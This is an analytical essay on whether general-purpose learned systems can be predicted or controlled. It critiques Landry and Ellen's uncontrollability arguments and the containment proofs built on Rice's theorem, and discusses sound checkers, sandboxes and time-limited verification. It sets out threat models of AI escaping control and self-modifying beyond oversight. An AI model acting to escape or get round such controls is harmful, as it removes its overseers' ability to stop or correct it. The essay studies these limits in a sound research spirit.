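# Predicting the behaviour of general-purpose learned systems: can inputs, internals and outputs be modelled well enough?

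## What would predicting a general-purpose learned system require, and why might it be impossible?

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), predictability is the degree to which people can tell in advance what a system will do. Most machines are routine to predict. Engineers wrote the rules that a lift or a payroll program follows, and when something goes wrong they can usually find the rule responsible. A *learned system* is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers, called weights, that an automated training process found. Engineers can't say what most of these weights are for. Some learned systems do a single job, such as reading number plates. *General-purpose* learned systems can take on tasks in many domains, including tasks that their makers never listed. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar example.

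To predict what a general-purpose learned system will do before relying on it, people would seem to need to know what will go into it, what happens inside it and what will come out. They would then have to compare the output with some standard of what they want. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, argues that nobody can do any of this well enough once a system is sufficiently complex, and therefore that nobody can establish in advance that a general AI is safe. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "predict" means and on how these systems work.

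### How language models and agents work

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, which are set randomly before training. During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The training algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the actual next token more probable, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

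Developers then train the model further on sample answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on problems whose solutions a program can check. They choose the training texts and how answers are scored, but they don't set the weights directly. A developer who wants the model to decline some kind of request can train it to do so, or ask for this in its instructions, and then check its outputs, but she can't write the rule into the weights herself.

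In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The program turns the user's text into tokens and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces intermediate numbers called activations. The result is a list of probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next one. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers.

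An *agent* is a language model inside a program that turns its outputs into actions, such as searching the web, running a command or sending an email. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train. It first outputs a search request. The railway's website returns a timetable, which is added to the model's text and affects its next output. After a few rounds, most of the agent's inputs are results of its own earlier outputs, and one different token near the start can lead to a different page, a different train and a different email. The agent's *internal state* is everything inside it that affects its next output, including the weights, the activations, the text so far and any notes it has stored. The *effects* are what happens in the world because of an output, such as a recipient cancelling a meeting after the agent outputs an email.

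### Four things that "predict" can mean

An *exact prediction* specifies the output that the system will give for a particular input. For example, someone who knows a friend's habits makes an exact prediction when they say what she will order at a café.

A *rate prediction* gives the frequency of some behaviour over a stated distribution of inputs. For example, a motor insurer knows roughly how many of its customers will crash next year, but has very little idea which ones.

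A *guarantee* shows that a behaviour will not occur on any input in a stated set. For example, the door switch on a microwave oven is meant to guarantee that no combination of buttons will start the oven while the door is open.

A *long-run prediction* is about the effects a system will have in the world over months or years. A town council makes one when it forecasts how a new bypass will affect high-street shops ten years later.

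People can have one of these without the others. The insurer knows the rate but can't predict individual cases exactly. The maker of the oven can give a guarantee without knowing what anyone will cook. A million trials without a failure support a low failure rate, but they don't guarantee that the next input won't cause one. And a secretary who could predict every word of a letter might still not know what its reader will do about it.

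### Landry's five requirements

Landry set out his argument in two conversations with Jim Rutt, a podcast host and former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. They recorded the earlier one, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released its model GPT-4, and the sequel, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, seventeen days later. Neither the show nor Landry has revised these rough transcripts, so the structure of the reasoning deserves more weight than any single phrase in it. Landry holds that to establish the safety of an AI system one would have to

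1. know the inputs that the system will receive;
2. model what happens inside it;
3. use that model to predict, or simulate, its outputs;
4. compare the predicted outputs with a standard of what is safe or wanted;
5. constrain the system, by keeping dangerous inputs from arriving or dangerous outputs from leaving.

He argues that each of the five is necessary, so the failure of any one would make prediction impossible, and that all five fail. He calls the result over-determined, meaning that several separate arguments lead to it. Some are mathematical and rely chiefly on Rice's theorem, which shows that no single algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Others rely on physics, including quantum uncertainty.

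Landry gives the example of a message from an alien civilisation. Analysts want to know whether reading it will harm humanity, but if the only sure way to find out is to read it, they learn the answer too late. Landry thinks running an AI system to see what it does has the same problem, because whoever runs it has already taken the risk.

He draws two conclusions. The weaker one, that nobody can show a general AI to be safe, depends on prediction. The stronger one is that a general AI is certain to be unsafe, because over long periods machinery will come to favour conditions that suit machinery and not living things. This doesn't follow from the weaker conclusion, since a system that can't be proved safe may still be safe. It rests on a separate argument, about something like natural selection among machines, which doesn't depend on prediction.

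### Ellen's five limits

Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with Landry and calls him a mentor, restated the list in terms of control engineering in *The Control Problem*, a forum post from June 2023. The post describes controlling a general AI as a loop of detecting, modelling, simulating, comparing and correcting. For each step, Ellen gives several possible limits, mostly as questions.

- **Detecting.** How much of what happens across a wide environment do local sensors pick up, given noise over distance and the detail that is lost when readings go into storage?
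- **Modelling.** Can the machinery hold a model of interactions more complex than itself, or of code that it will learn later from inputs nobody knows yet?
- **Simulating.** Can it compute effects as fast as they spread, if no shortcut exists and small disturbances grow into large ones?
- **Comparing.** How does it weigh different kinds of effect against each other, and whose values supply the reference?
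- **Correcting.** Can it respond in time, and can local actuators undo effects that have already spread?

Despite the resemblance to Landry's list, the task is different. Landry describes people, or an algorithm working for them, modelling the AI, whereas Ellen describes the AI modelling the world so that it can keep its own effects within the range that humans can survive. A failure by the AI would bear on long-run prediction, but not on whether a tester can predict how often a chatbot will give bad medical advice next week.

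Ellen adds that whatever escapes control at one step compounds with what escapes at the next. By that reasoning, a loop that catches 90 per cent of what matters at each of five steps catches about 59 per cent overall. But this calculation treats the loop as if it ran once, and feedback exists to correct for imperfect steps. A thermostat with a crude sensor keeps a room comfortable because it measures again a minute later. One reader raised a similar objection, pointing out that semiconductor factories have faults all the time and that people and machines notice and correct them. Ellen answered that a factory that needs living workers has to stay tolerable for them, and that a fully automated economy would lose this check. That may be true, but it is an argument about incentives in a distant future and does not show that errors in a control loop must accumulate.

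Ellen acknowledges in the post that every method of control is incomplete, and asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. This is surely the right question, but answering it requires estimates of how much control, over which effects and for how long, and there are none in the post.

The definitions also come close to assuming unpredictability. *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen's reference page on the Alignment Forum, adopts Landry's definition of general AI, which includes an irreducible possibility of self-modification. The same definition makes it undecidable (no algorithm could settle it in every case) whether the builders have fixed all aspects of the system's agency. "Long term" means, in practice, over a thousand years. A language model with fixed weights does not fit this definition, so Ellen's 2023 post placed GPT-4 in a fuzzy gap between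 narrow and general AI. Landry, talking to Rutt, called GPT-4 already general in one sense, because it responds across many domains. An argument about a self-modifying machine does not carry over to a chatbot that covers many domains just because both are called "general AI".

### From "not always" to "never"

If all five requirements are necessary, the argument is valid, and its conclusion depends on the claim that the requirements cannot be met. In the March 14 conversation, Landry supports that claim with five statements about what people cannot *always* do. For example, they cannot always know a system's inputs completely and accurately, model its internals, or predict its outputs.

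All of this is true, but it is much too weak to support Landry's conclusion. It shows that people cannot predict some systems well enough to rely on them. Landry needs to show that this holds for every general-purpose system, or at least for every one that anybody is likely to build. Doctors cannot always tell from a blood test whether a patient is ill, but that does not make blood tests useless. Predicting a system well enough to rely on it also may not require complete and accurate knowledge of its inputs, since someone without such knowledge may still know plenty about them.

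In the later conversation Landry does address the question of degree, but he gives two answers that are hard to reconcile. He first grants that people can get an approximate understanding of the inputs and of what the system might do, and can sometimes make a rather weak comparison with what they want. He objects that such approximations fall short of the threshold that the danger requires. A little later he denies that any approximation is possible. He says that nobody can tell whether a system will be even a tenth aligned with human interests over ten minutes, and that nobody has any information about its internals at an arbitrary future moment.

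The complaint about thresholds is reasonable, and evidence could support or undermine it for each system. The claim that we have no information at all is harder to defend. A company that has logged a million customer conversations with a fixed model can predict a great deal about the next ten minutes of conversations. Its record is information even though some of its predictions will be wrong. Anyone who holds the model's file also has complete information about its weights, because they can read every one, but they don't understand what the weights do together.

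*Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a related forum post (AGI is artificial general intelligence), takes the same step as Landry. One reader objected that the post gave no support for the assertion "that nothing at all can work". The reader thought the post made good points but asked for its definitive claims to be weakened to match their support.

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more carefully from "not certain" to "not good enough". He quotes a distinction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, drew between two uses of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and being unable to see how a thing could work. Yudkowsky had always meant the second, but Yampolskiy aims for the first. He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, never AI that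 is 100 per cent safe, and adds that anything less than 100 per cent is insufficient where the survival of humanity is at stake. His argument therefore depends on a premise about the size of the stakes, which he does state. The same standard would close every laboratory that keeps samples of smallpox, and no theorem can establish how much risk people ought to accept.

Whether control is impossible also depends on how it is defined. Sawsan Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements, and concludes that it is unattainable. That is very likely true, but the definition is so strict that nobody has complete control of a horse either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a less demanding definition, the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it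 behaves in unwanted ways. A person can stop a machine without having foreseen what it would do, provided that they notice in time and the switch works. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), who catalogued impossibility theorems relevant to AI, note that such a theorem shows only that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim", so it may not apply if the problem is described differently.

### The bridge

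Rutt himself pointed out that nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stay up, which he had learned in civil engineering courses when young. No one designs for a magnitude 11 earthquake directly underneath, or for a 500-mile-an-hour wind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted itself apart, and even with every known remedy in place, an engineer cannot quite rule out some runaway vibration from traffic. Engineers instead reduce the risk until it is small enough to go ahead. Rutt concluded that Rice's theorem has little relevance, and that AI safety is a problem for engineering and not for mathematics.

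Landry replied that bridges and AI systems differ in kind. Engineers have equations for the stresses and forces in a bridge, and the calculated bridge behaves much like the real one, so more work improves the approximation. With AI, he said, they have no such model, and more work does not bring them closer to anything. He compared the bridge to an infinite sum that converges on a value and AI to one that never does. He wanted the kind of threshold that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air-safety regulator, applies to passenger aircraft, rather than perfection.

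The comparison with sums does not quite support his argument. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges to 1. The sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … never converges, because its running total alternates between 1 and 0, but the average of those running totals converges to 1/2. Predicting a rate requires only a steady average, which a quantity can have without converging. So even if a system's individual outputs are erratic or chaotic, its rates may still be predictable.

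Landry's appeal to aviation is stronger, perhaps stronger than he made it. Regulators ask that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable", which engineers commonly take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can fly test aircraft for a billion hours to check this figure, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results using a model of how the parts fit together. Without such a model, the number of tests limits how low a failure rate they can establish. A bridge therefore does differ from a system whose insides nobody can model, and the difference matters most for behaviour that is both very rare and very harmful. It hardly matters for behaviour that appears once in a hundred conversations. Landry claimed in March 2023 that no usable model of an AI system's insides exists, which is an empirical claim that later work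 could overturn.

### Are all five requirements necessary?

Landry says every item on the list must hold, but the four kinds of prediction don't all seem to require every item.

Take rates. An auditor draws *n* inputs at random from the stated distribution, runs the system on each, and counts how often the behaviour occurs. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sample size that is enough to put the observed rate within a margin ε of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ:

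n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or on how well anyone understands them, so the figure is the same for a bent coin and a model with a trillion weights. The auditor does need a way to recognise the behaviour, which is a form of requirement 4, and needs future inputs to come from the same distribution as the sample, which is a weak form of requirement 1. The auditor does not need a model of the internals, which is requirement 2. Rutt proposed this kind of mass testing, and Landry broadly agreed with it for a system whose inputs stay similar in kind, but he worried about outputs that later become inputs.

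One can predict a system's behaviour exactly by running a copy of it on the given input with the same random numbers. The copy is a model in the sense that it reproduces the behaviour, but whoever runs it doesn't need to understand how it works. Landry's alien message raises an objection here, since running the copy might itself be dangerous. The strength of this objection depends on what effects the outputs have. Reading the aliens' message already exposes the reader to it, whereas a language model's test answers have almost no effects if they go into a log file. An agent is harder to rehearse accurately because its later inputs depend on how its surroundings respond to its actions, so those responses would have to be copied too.

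Landry's requirement to model the internals is strongest when the goal is a guarantee. When there are too many inputs to try one by one, no amount of sampling gives a guarantee, so we need to know something about either how the system works or what surrounds it. An agent with no access to a bank account, for example, cannot empty the account, whatever it computes. When the surroundings provide the guarantee in this way, the constraint (requirement 5) replaces the prediction (requirement 3).

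Inspection can also replace prediction. A clerk who reads every letter a model drafts, and posts only the good ones, compares and constrains without predicting anything. She will miss things, and she cannot keep up with a system that writes ten thousand letters an hour. These are serious practical limits on inspection, but Landry's argument was about prediction. Several of his requirements therefore look like alternatives. Someone weak on one may make up for it with another, and failing to meet one does not by itself mean the others fail.

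The list is closest to right for long-run prediction, but there it is too short. Predicting what a system will have done to the world in ten years requires a model of the world as well as a model of the system.

### The good regulator theorem

"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, did not prove that control requires a model, though it is usually summarised that way. Readers who know some cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication, may think its theorem supports requirement 2. If the paper had proved that control requires a model, and if nobody could model a general AI, Landry's conclusion would follow immediately.

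Conant and Ashby proved a narrower claim. A system is in some state *s*, which occurs with a fixed probability. A regulator responds with an action *r*, possibly chosen at random, and a fixed rule ψ determines the outcome, *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). They call the regulator good when it makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by the entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

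If the regulator's actions in some state lead sometimes to outcome z₁ and sometimes to z₂, always producing whichever is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided and lower its entropy. A regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy therefore never mixes outcomes within a state. It might still alternate between actions that have the same outcome, but this is unnecessary, so the simplest of the best regulators takes only one action in each state. The theorem is that this regulator's action is a function of the system's state, *r* = h(*s*), and this function is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

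This kind of model can contain very little information. A thermostat's model has two entries, "cold: heating on" and "warm: heating off", and nothing about walls or weather. If a single action produces the same outcome in every state, the simplest best regulator always performs that action, and its "model" contains no information about the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the actual state, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted that state. It applies only to the best possible regulators, not to adequate ones. A regulator counts as best if it always produces the same outcome, even a disastrous one.

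Ellen has described the theorem as demonstrating a limit on how far a system can model something more complex than itself. That description is closer to another of Ashby's results, the law of requisite variety, which the 2023 post also cites. Under this law, a regulator with few available responses cannot hold an outcome steady against many disturbances that each call for a different response. Only differences that call for different responses count, which is why a switch with two positions can cope with endlessly varied weather. To use the law against the control of AI, someone would have to show that the disturbances that matter for safety outnumber the available responses, not just that the world is more complicated than the controller.

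### What Landry means by "proof"

Landry has claimed that one can know with complete certainty that nobody can align a general AI, and his writings use words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom". Critics on the online forums where the argument circulated complained that he uses these words in his own sense, which comes from a 517-page book of metaphysics. One critic went through a shorter version of the book, could not make sense of it, and called the non-standard use of "proof" a strong negative signal.

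Ellen answered that nobody had claimed a *mathematical* proof, that Landry had used a different kind of formal analytic notation, and that the two of them now said "formal reasoning" to avoid the confusion. The complaint affects how much anyone should defer to the argument, though it does not refute it. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without sharing its author's philosophy, but nobody can yet check this argument that way.

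Ellen and Landry set out to fix this. Their project call, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, written for a research programme that ran from January to April 2025, states that no theorem in mathematical notation yet proves that a general AI would escape control. They planned to construct one and draft at least one paper by April. Anders Sandberg, who is known for his work on existential risk, joined them after five conversations with Landry about the model.

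In Sandberg's description of the problem, which is the clearest available, the AI is a function from bit strings to bit strings, and so is the system meant to keep it aligned. Each function has a circuit complexity, which is roughly the number of logic gates needed to compute it, and a "hashiness", which is the degree to which it scrambles information. (In a good cryptographic hash function, changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output.) The task is to find out when an alignment function of a given size can and cannot keep the AI function's output within a desired set. A theorem of this kind would be useful, but applying it would require knowing how hashy real learned systems are. There is some reason to expect them to be much less hashy than a cryptographic function, since training rewards them for treating similar inputs similarly.

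The results so far are modest. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, the programme's own summary, describes the project as a "first, exploratory step" towards learning which quantities matter and how fast the resources needed for control grow with them. It leaves open whether that growth is linear, exponential or marked by abrupt jumps. Landry's argument depends on the answer. If the resources grow linearly with the size of the system, a determined developer can supply them, whereas exponential growth would make control infeasible quite soon.

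In June 2025 several of the same people planned to meet at the University of Louisville for a *Limits to Control Workshop*. Sandberg was scheduled to speak there on theoretical limits to control, under the question "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The hosts' announcement, HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, included in its reading list a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. Landry was not an author. In January 2026 the forum's index page for the field, *Limits to Control*, listed ten posts and no formal paper. In November 2026 the workshop's page still had an unfilled section for proceedings, and the forthcoming paper does not appear to have come out.

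## Does Rice's theorem make prediction impossible?

Landry's mathematical case rests mainly on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about computer programs in general and builds on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem

To define calculation precisely, Turing described a simple imaginary computer, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head. A fixed table then determines which symbol it writes there, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. In certain states the machine stops, or *halts*, and what remains on the tape is its output.

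As far as anyone knows, Turing machines can compute anything any other computer can, though usually far more slowly. Some Turing machines are *universal*, meaning they can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of it and its input. A laptop is universal in the same sense, apart from its limited memory, because it can run whatever program someone installs.

A program that adds two numbers halts, but one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might halt the next day.

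Turing showed that there is no such method. Suppose that someone has written one, a program HALTS(p, x) that always finishes and always gives the right answer about program p on input x. She can then write a second program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program p and does the following:

1. Run HALTS(p, p), to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, loop forever.
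3. If the answer is no, halt.

Now she runs CONTRARY on its own text. CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS answers that it will halt, and halts if HALTS answers that it will loop forever. HALTS is wrong either way, so it can't be right about every program.

CONTRARY's behaviour can be easy to predict. Suppose an attempt at HALTS always answers "no". The CONTRARY built from it then halts at once, and anyone can see that it will. Every attempt at HALTS fails on some program, but a different attempt may get that program right.

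### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice extended this result from halting to almost everything that programs do. His theorem covers *semantic* properties, which depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input, not on its code. "Returns 4 when asked for 2 + 2" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than a hundred lines", which anyone can check by counting, is not. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack, is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

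The proof turns any question about halting into a question about the property. Suppose the property is "replies politely to every message" and POLITE is a program that has it. To find out whether a machine T halts on an input I, we write a new program that, whenever it receives a message, first runs T on I, discards the result, and then replies exactly as POLITE would.

If T halts on I, the new program eventually gives a polite reply to every message, so it has the property. If T runs forever, the new program never replies, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

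The same proof works for any other non-trivial semantic property, but it needs one change when a program that never replies has the property. Such a program has the property "never replies rudely", and would have most properties that people think of as safety. The second step then uses a rude program instead of a polite one, and the new program is safe exactly when T does *not* halt.

### A perfect harm-checker

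*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), is the best-known application of this reasoning to AI. They considered a machine far more intelligent than any human and assumed that containing it would require an algorithm, Harm(R, D). This algorithm would determine whether a program R will harm anyone when it runs on an input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world. A second algorithm would then allow R to run only if Harm classified it as harmless.

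They imagined a program called HaltHarm, which takes a machine T and an input I. It runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people. T has no contact with the outside world, so running it is harmless. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. A perfect harm-checker would have to get this right for every T and I, and so would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

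The proof is correct, but it still allows a checker whose only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs. For example, a checker could reject every program that contains the harmful instruction. It would reject some versions of HaltHarm that are harmless because T runs forever, but it would never approve a harmful one. Computer scientists call a checker *sound* if it never approves a bad program, and *complete* if it approves every good one. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is both sound and complete, but safety mostly requires soundness.

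Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. A sound checker's usefulness depends on how few good programs it rejects. With HaltHarm the number is small because harm has its own instruction, which a checker can detect. But an AI agent that sends emails could do harm through the same operation it uses for ordinary work, so a checker that banned the operation would also block that work.

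Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a harm-checker would have to simulate the program it checks. Their proof doesn't depend on this claim, which isn't true in general, as the earlier example of an agent with no access to a bank account shows.

They concede that people could still check programs approximately, with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is a much bigger concession than the title of their article suggests, because the rate could be one in a billion, the kind of threshold Landry borrowed from aviation. Their theorem therefore can't show that a threshold like Landry's is out of reach. But they don't explain how to achieve such a rate, or over which collection of programs it would hold, so the concession offers little reassurance.

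*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), is more candid about everyday software, pointing out that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events ending in nuclear war. People open apps anyway, and are right to feel confident. The preprint questions whether this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, because it is harder to make assumptions about systems that learn. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from the properties of learned systems rather than from computability theory.

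### One method for all programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied soon after the article came out. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what this program will do, even though Rice's theorem applies to the set of all programs, which includes this one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

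Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether people can predict advanced AI, make the same objection with calculators. One can write a program that works as a calculator unless some machine T halts, after which it gives wrong answers. By the usual argument, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it is a reliable calculator, yet manufacturers have been making reliable calculators for decades.

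The objection is correct. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. If people can't tell which program is right, it's because they don't know enough about the case.

An example in the 2016 preprint has since illustrated this. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes the most symbols before halting of any machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the preprint came out, the best five-state machine known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about forty others remained unresolved, and any of them might have beaten it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines, using different methods for different kinds, and confirmed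 the record with a computer-checked proof. This came 35 years after the record-holder was discovered, even though the machines had only five states, so a program can be hard to predict even when no theorem rules out predicting it.

An engineer designing a calculator can choose a design that she knows how to analyse, whereas a universal checker must handle any program it is given. The developer of a learned system, such as a language model, has less choice than the engineer, because training selects weights for performance and not for ease of analysis. The calculator example therefore shows that if learned systems are unpredictable, Rice's theorem isn't the reason, but it doesn't show that they are predictable.

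Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the objection but argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever declares a system safe. Strictly speaking, they say, nobody can meet that burden for a system that can simulate every Turing machine, as language models with outside storage can. This goes too far, because a system that can run any program can still be guaranteed not to do certain things. A web browser is as universal as any computer, since it runs whatever program a web page contains, but it runs those programs inside a *sandbox*, which stops them from reading the user's files. If the sandbox has no flaws, no program the browser ever runs will read those files, even though some other questions about the programs, such as whether they will finish, remain undecidable.

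CSER answered the worry about universal systems differently, arguing that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, when people use agents largely to write and run code. The better part of the reply is that a system can be able to run any program without choosing programs at random. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but she will generally pick one that is likely to finish and to help with her task.

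### A short program that nobody could predict

Even a program of a dozen lines can defeat people who understand every line of it. Let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide n, and let Hₙ be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Consider a program that starts at n = 2 and tests whether

σ(n) > Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

If so, it halts; otherwise it moves on to the next n. At n = 12, for example, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the program carries on.

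The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that some n passes this test if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859, and it is about the zeros of a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The program therefore halts only if the hypothesis is false. It has no inputs, weights or randomness, yet for a long time nobody knew whether it would halt.

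On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the communities that work on Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). We therefore now know that the program will never halt. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the proof settles the question for only one program.

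This gives Landry some support. People knew all of the program's code and it had no inputs, so they met his first two requirements as fully as anyone could, but they still couldn't say whether it would ever stop.

The way the question was settled is less helpful to him, because mathematicians had a guarantee about the program's behaviour before they had a full explanation of it. Nobody waited for the program to finish or needed to follow the whole proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide for human readers, drafted within two days of the announcement. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright, though the Lean version does prove the result.

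People didn't know whether the program would *ever* halt, but anyone could find out whether it would halt within ten minutes by running it for that long.

### Landry's ten minutes

On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry cited Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can tell whether a system will be even a tenth aligned over ten minutes. This misapplies the theorem, because the time limit makes the question decidable.

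A Turing machine reads one symbol per step, so in t steps it reads at most t symbols, and nothing further along the tape can affect what it does in that time. If there are k possible symbols, counting the blank, at most kᵗ different stretches of tape could matter. Running the machine for t steps on each of them takes at most t × kᵗ steps in total, so the procedure always finishes. The results show whether the machine does a given thing within t steps on any input at all, and on what share of the inputs it does so. This method works for any Turing machine. In principle, it also works for a machine that receives new inputs as it runs, provided that it still takes in at most one symbol per step.

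The obstacle is the amount of computation needed. With two symbols and only a hundred steps, there are about 10³⁰ stretches of tape to try. But people can often reduce the computation by exploiting a program's structure, whereas no algorithm exists for an undecidable problem. For a single known input, it is enough to run a copy for ten minutes. HaltHarm also poses no problem under a time limit. We can find out whether it will do harm within ten minutes by running T on I for that long, with the harmful instruction removed. If T is still running, the harm won't have started.

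Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the formal reason why Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions with a time limit. Suppose two programs give identical outputs, but one takes a second and the other takes a century. Semantic properties depend only on outputs, so the two programs share all of them. A property with a time limit can hold for just one of the programs, so it isn't semantic and the theorem doesn't apply. Fox points out that a property that isn't semantic can still be undecidable, such as "halts on every input and has an even number of lines". Questions about what a system does within ten minutes are decidable because a finite search can answer them.

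Fox uses the same distinction against a different conclusion of Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued from Rice's theorem that nobody may be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Fox suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, however good the answers were. Intelligence would then depend partly on speed, so it wouldn't be a semantic property and the theorem wouldn't show that it is undecidable.

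Perhaps Landry meant that alignment depends on a system's effects in the world and not on its outputs. That is a sensible view, but it takes the question outside Rice's theorem, which is about what programs compute. One could treat the state of the world as part of the program's input, as Alfonseca and colleagues do. If a finite description of the world is enough, the calculation over ten minutes would again be finite, and the main difficulty would be obtaining that description.

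The theorem doesn't rule out approximate answers either, although Landry thought it did. Rice proved only that no algorithm gives the exact answer for every program, and the auditor's sampling method works on any program if each run has a time limit.

### Finite systems and systems that change themselves

If a time limit removes the undecidability, a memory limit should too, and every real computer has one. In 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding Rice's theorem by building AI only from machines that are certain to halt. In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that this kind of restriction doesn't solve the problem. He grants that exhaustive search can settle any safety question about one fixed, finite system, though it may take an enormous amount of computation. But he argues that people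 need a guarantee across *all* finite systems, and that this is undecidable.

He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950: no algorithm can determine, for every statement in first-order logic (the logic of "every" and "some"), whether it is true in every finite structure. The proof again uses halting. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement that describes a complete run as a grid, in which each row shows the tape at one moment, each row follows from the one before by the machine's table, and the machine halts in some row. A finite grid fits this description if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell which statements are true in every finite structure could also tell which descriptions no finite grid fits, and so would solve the halting problem.

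Such a guarantee seems unnecessary, however. A hospital that wants to know whether a system is safe on its own servers has only one configuration to check, or perhaps a few. Even the set of all configurations up to a certain size is finite. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself might end up in any configuration, but that is true only if nothing limits the hardware it can acquire.

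His main result is about self-modification itself. He represents it as a fixed rule that takes any program and produces the program it will turn into, and asks whether an algorithm can tell in advance if the change will leave a program's status as safe or unsafe as it was. The theorem assumes that

- the new program's behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour, and not on its code;
- a program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after the change;
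- the change makes at least one safe program unsafe.

Given the first assumption, "keeps its status" is a semantic property. The silent program has it and the spoiled program lacks it, so the property isn't trivial. By Rice's theorem, therefore, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will keep its status after the change.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when people *know* that a system is safe, no algorithm can determine whether it will still be safe after its next modification, but this doesn't follow. In his example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification makes it respond only to the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so for a system known to be safe, an algorithm can always answer "no" and be right. The hard part in this example is finding out whether the program was safe to begin with.

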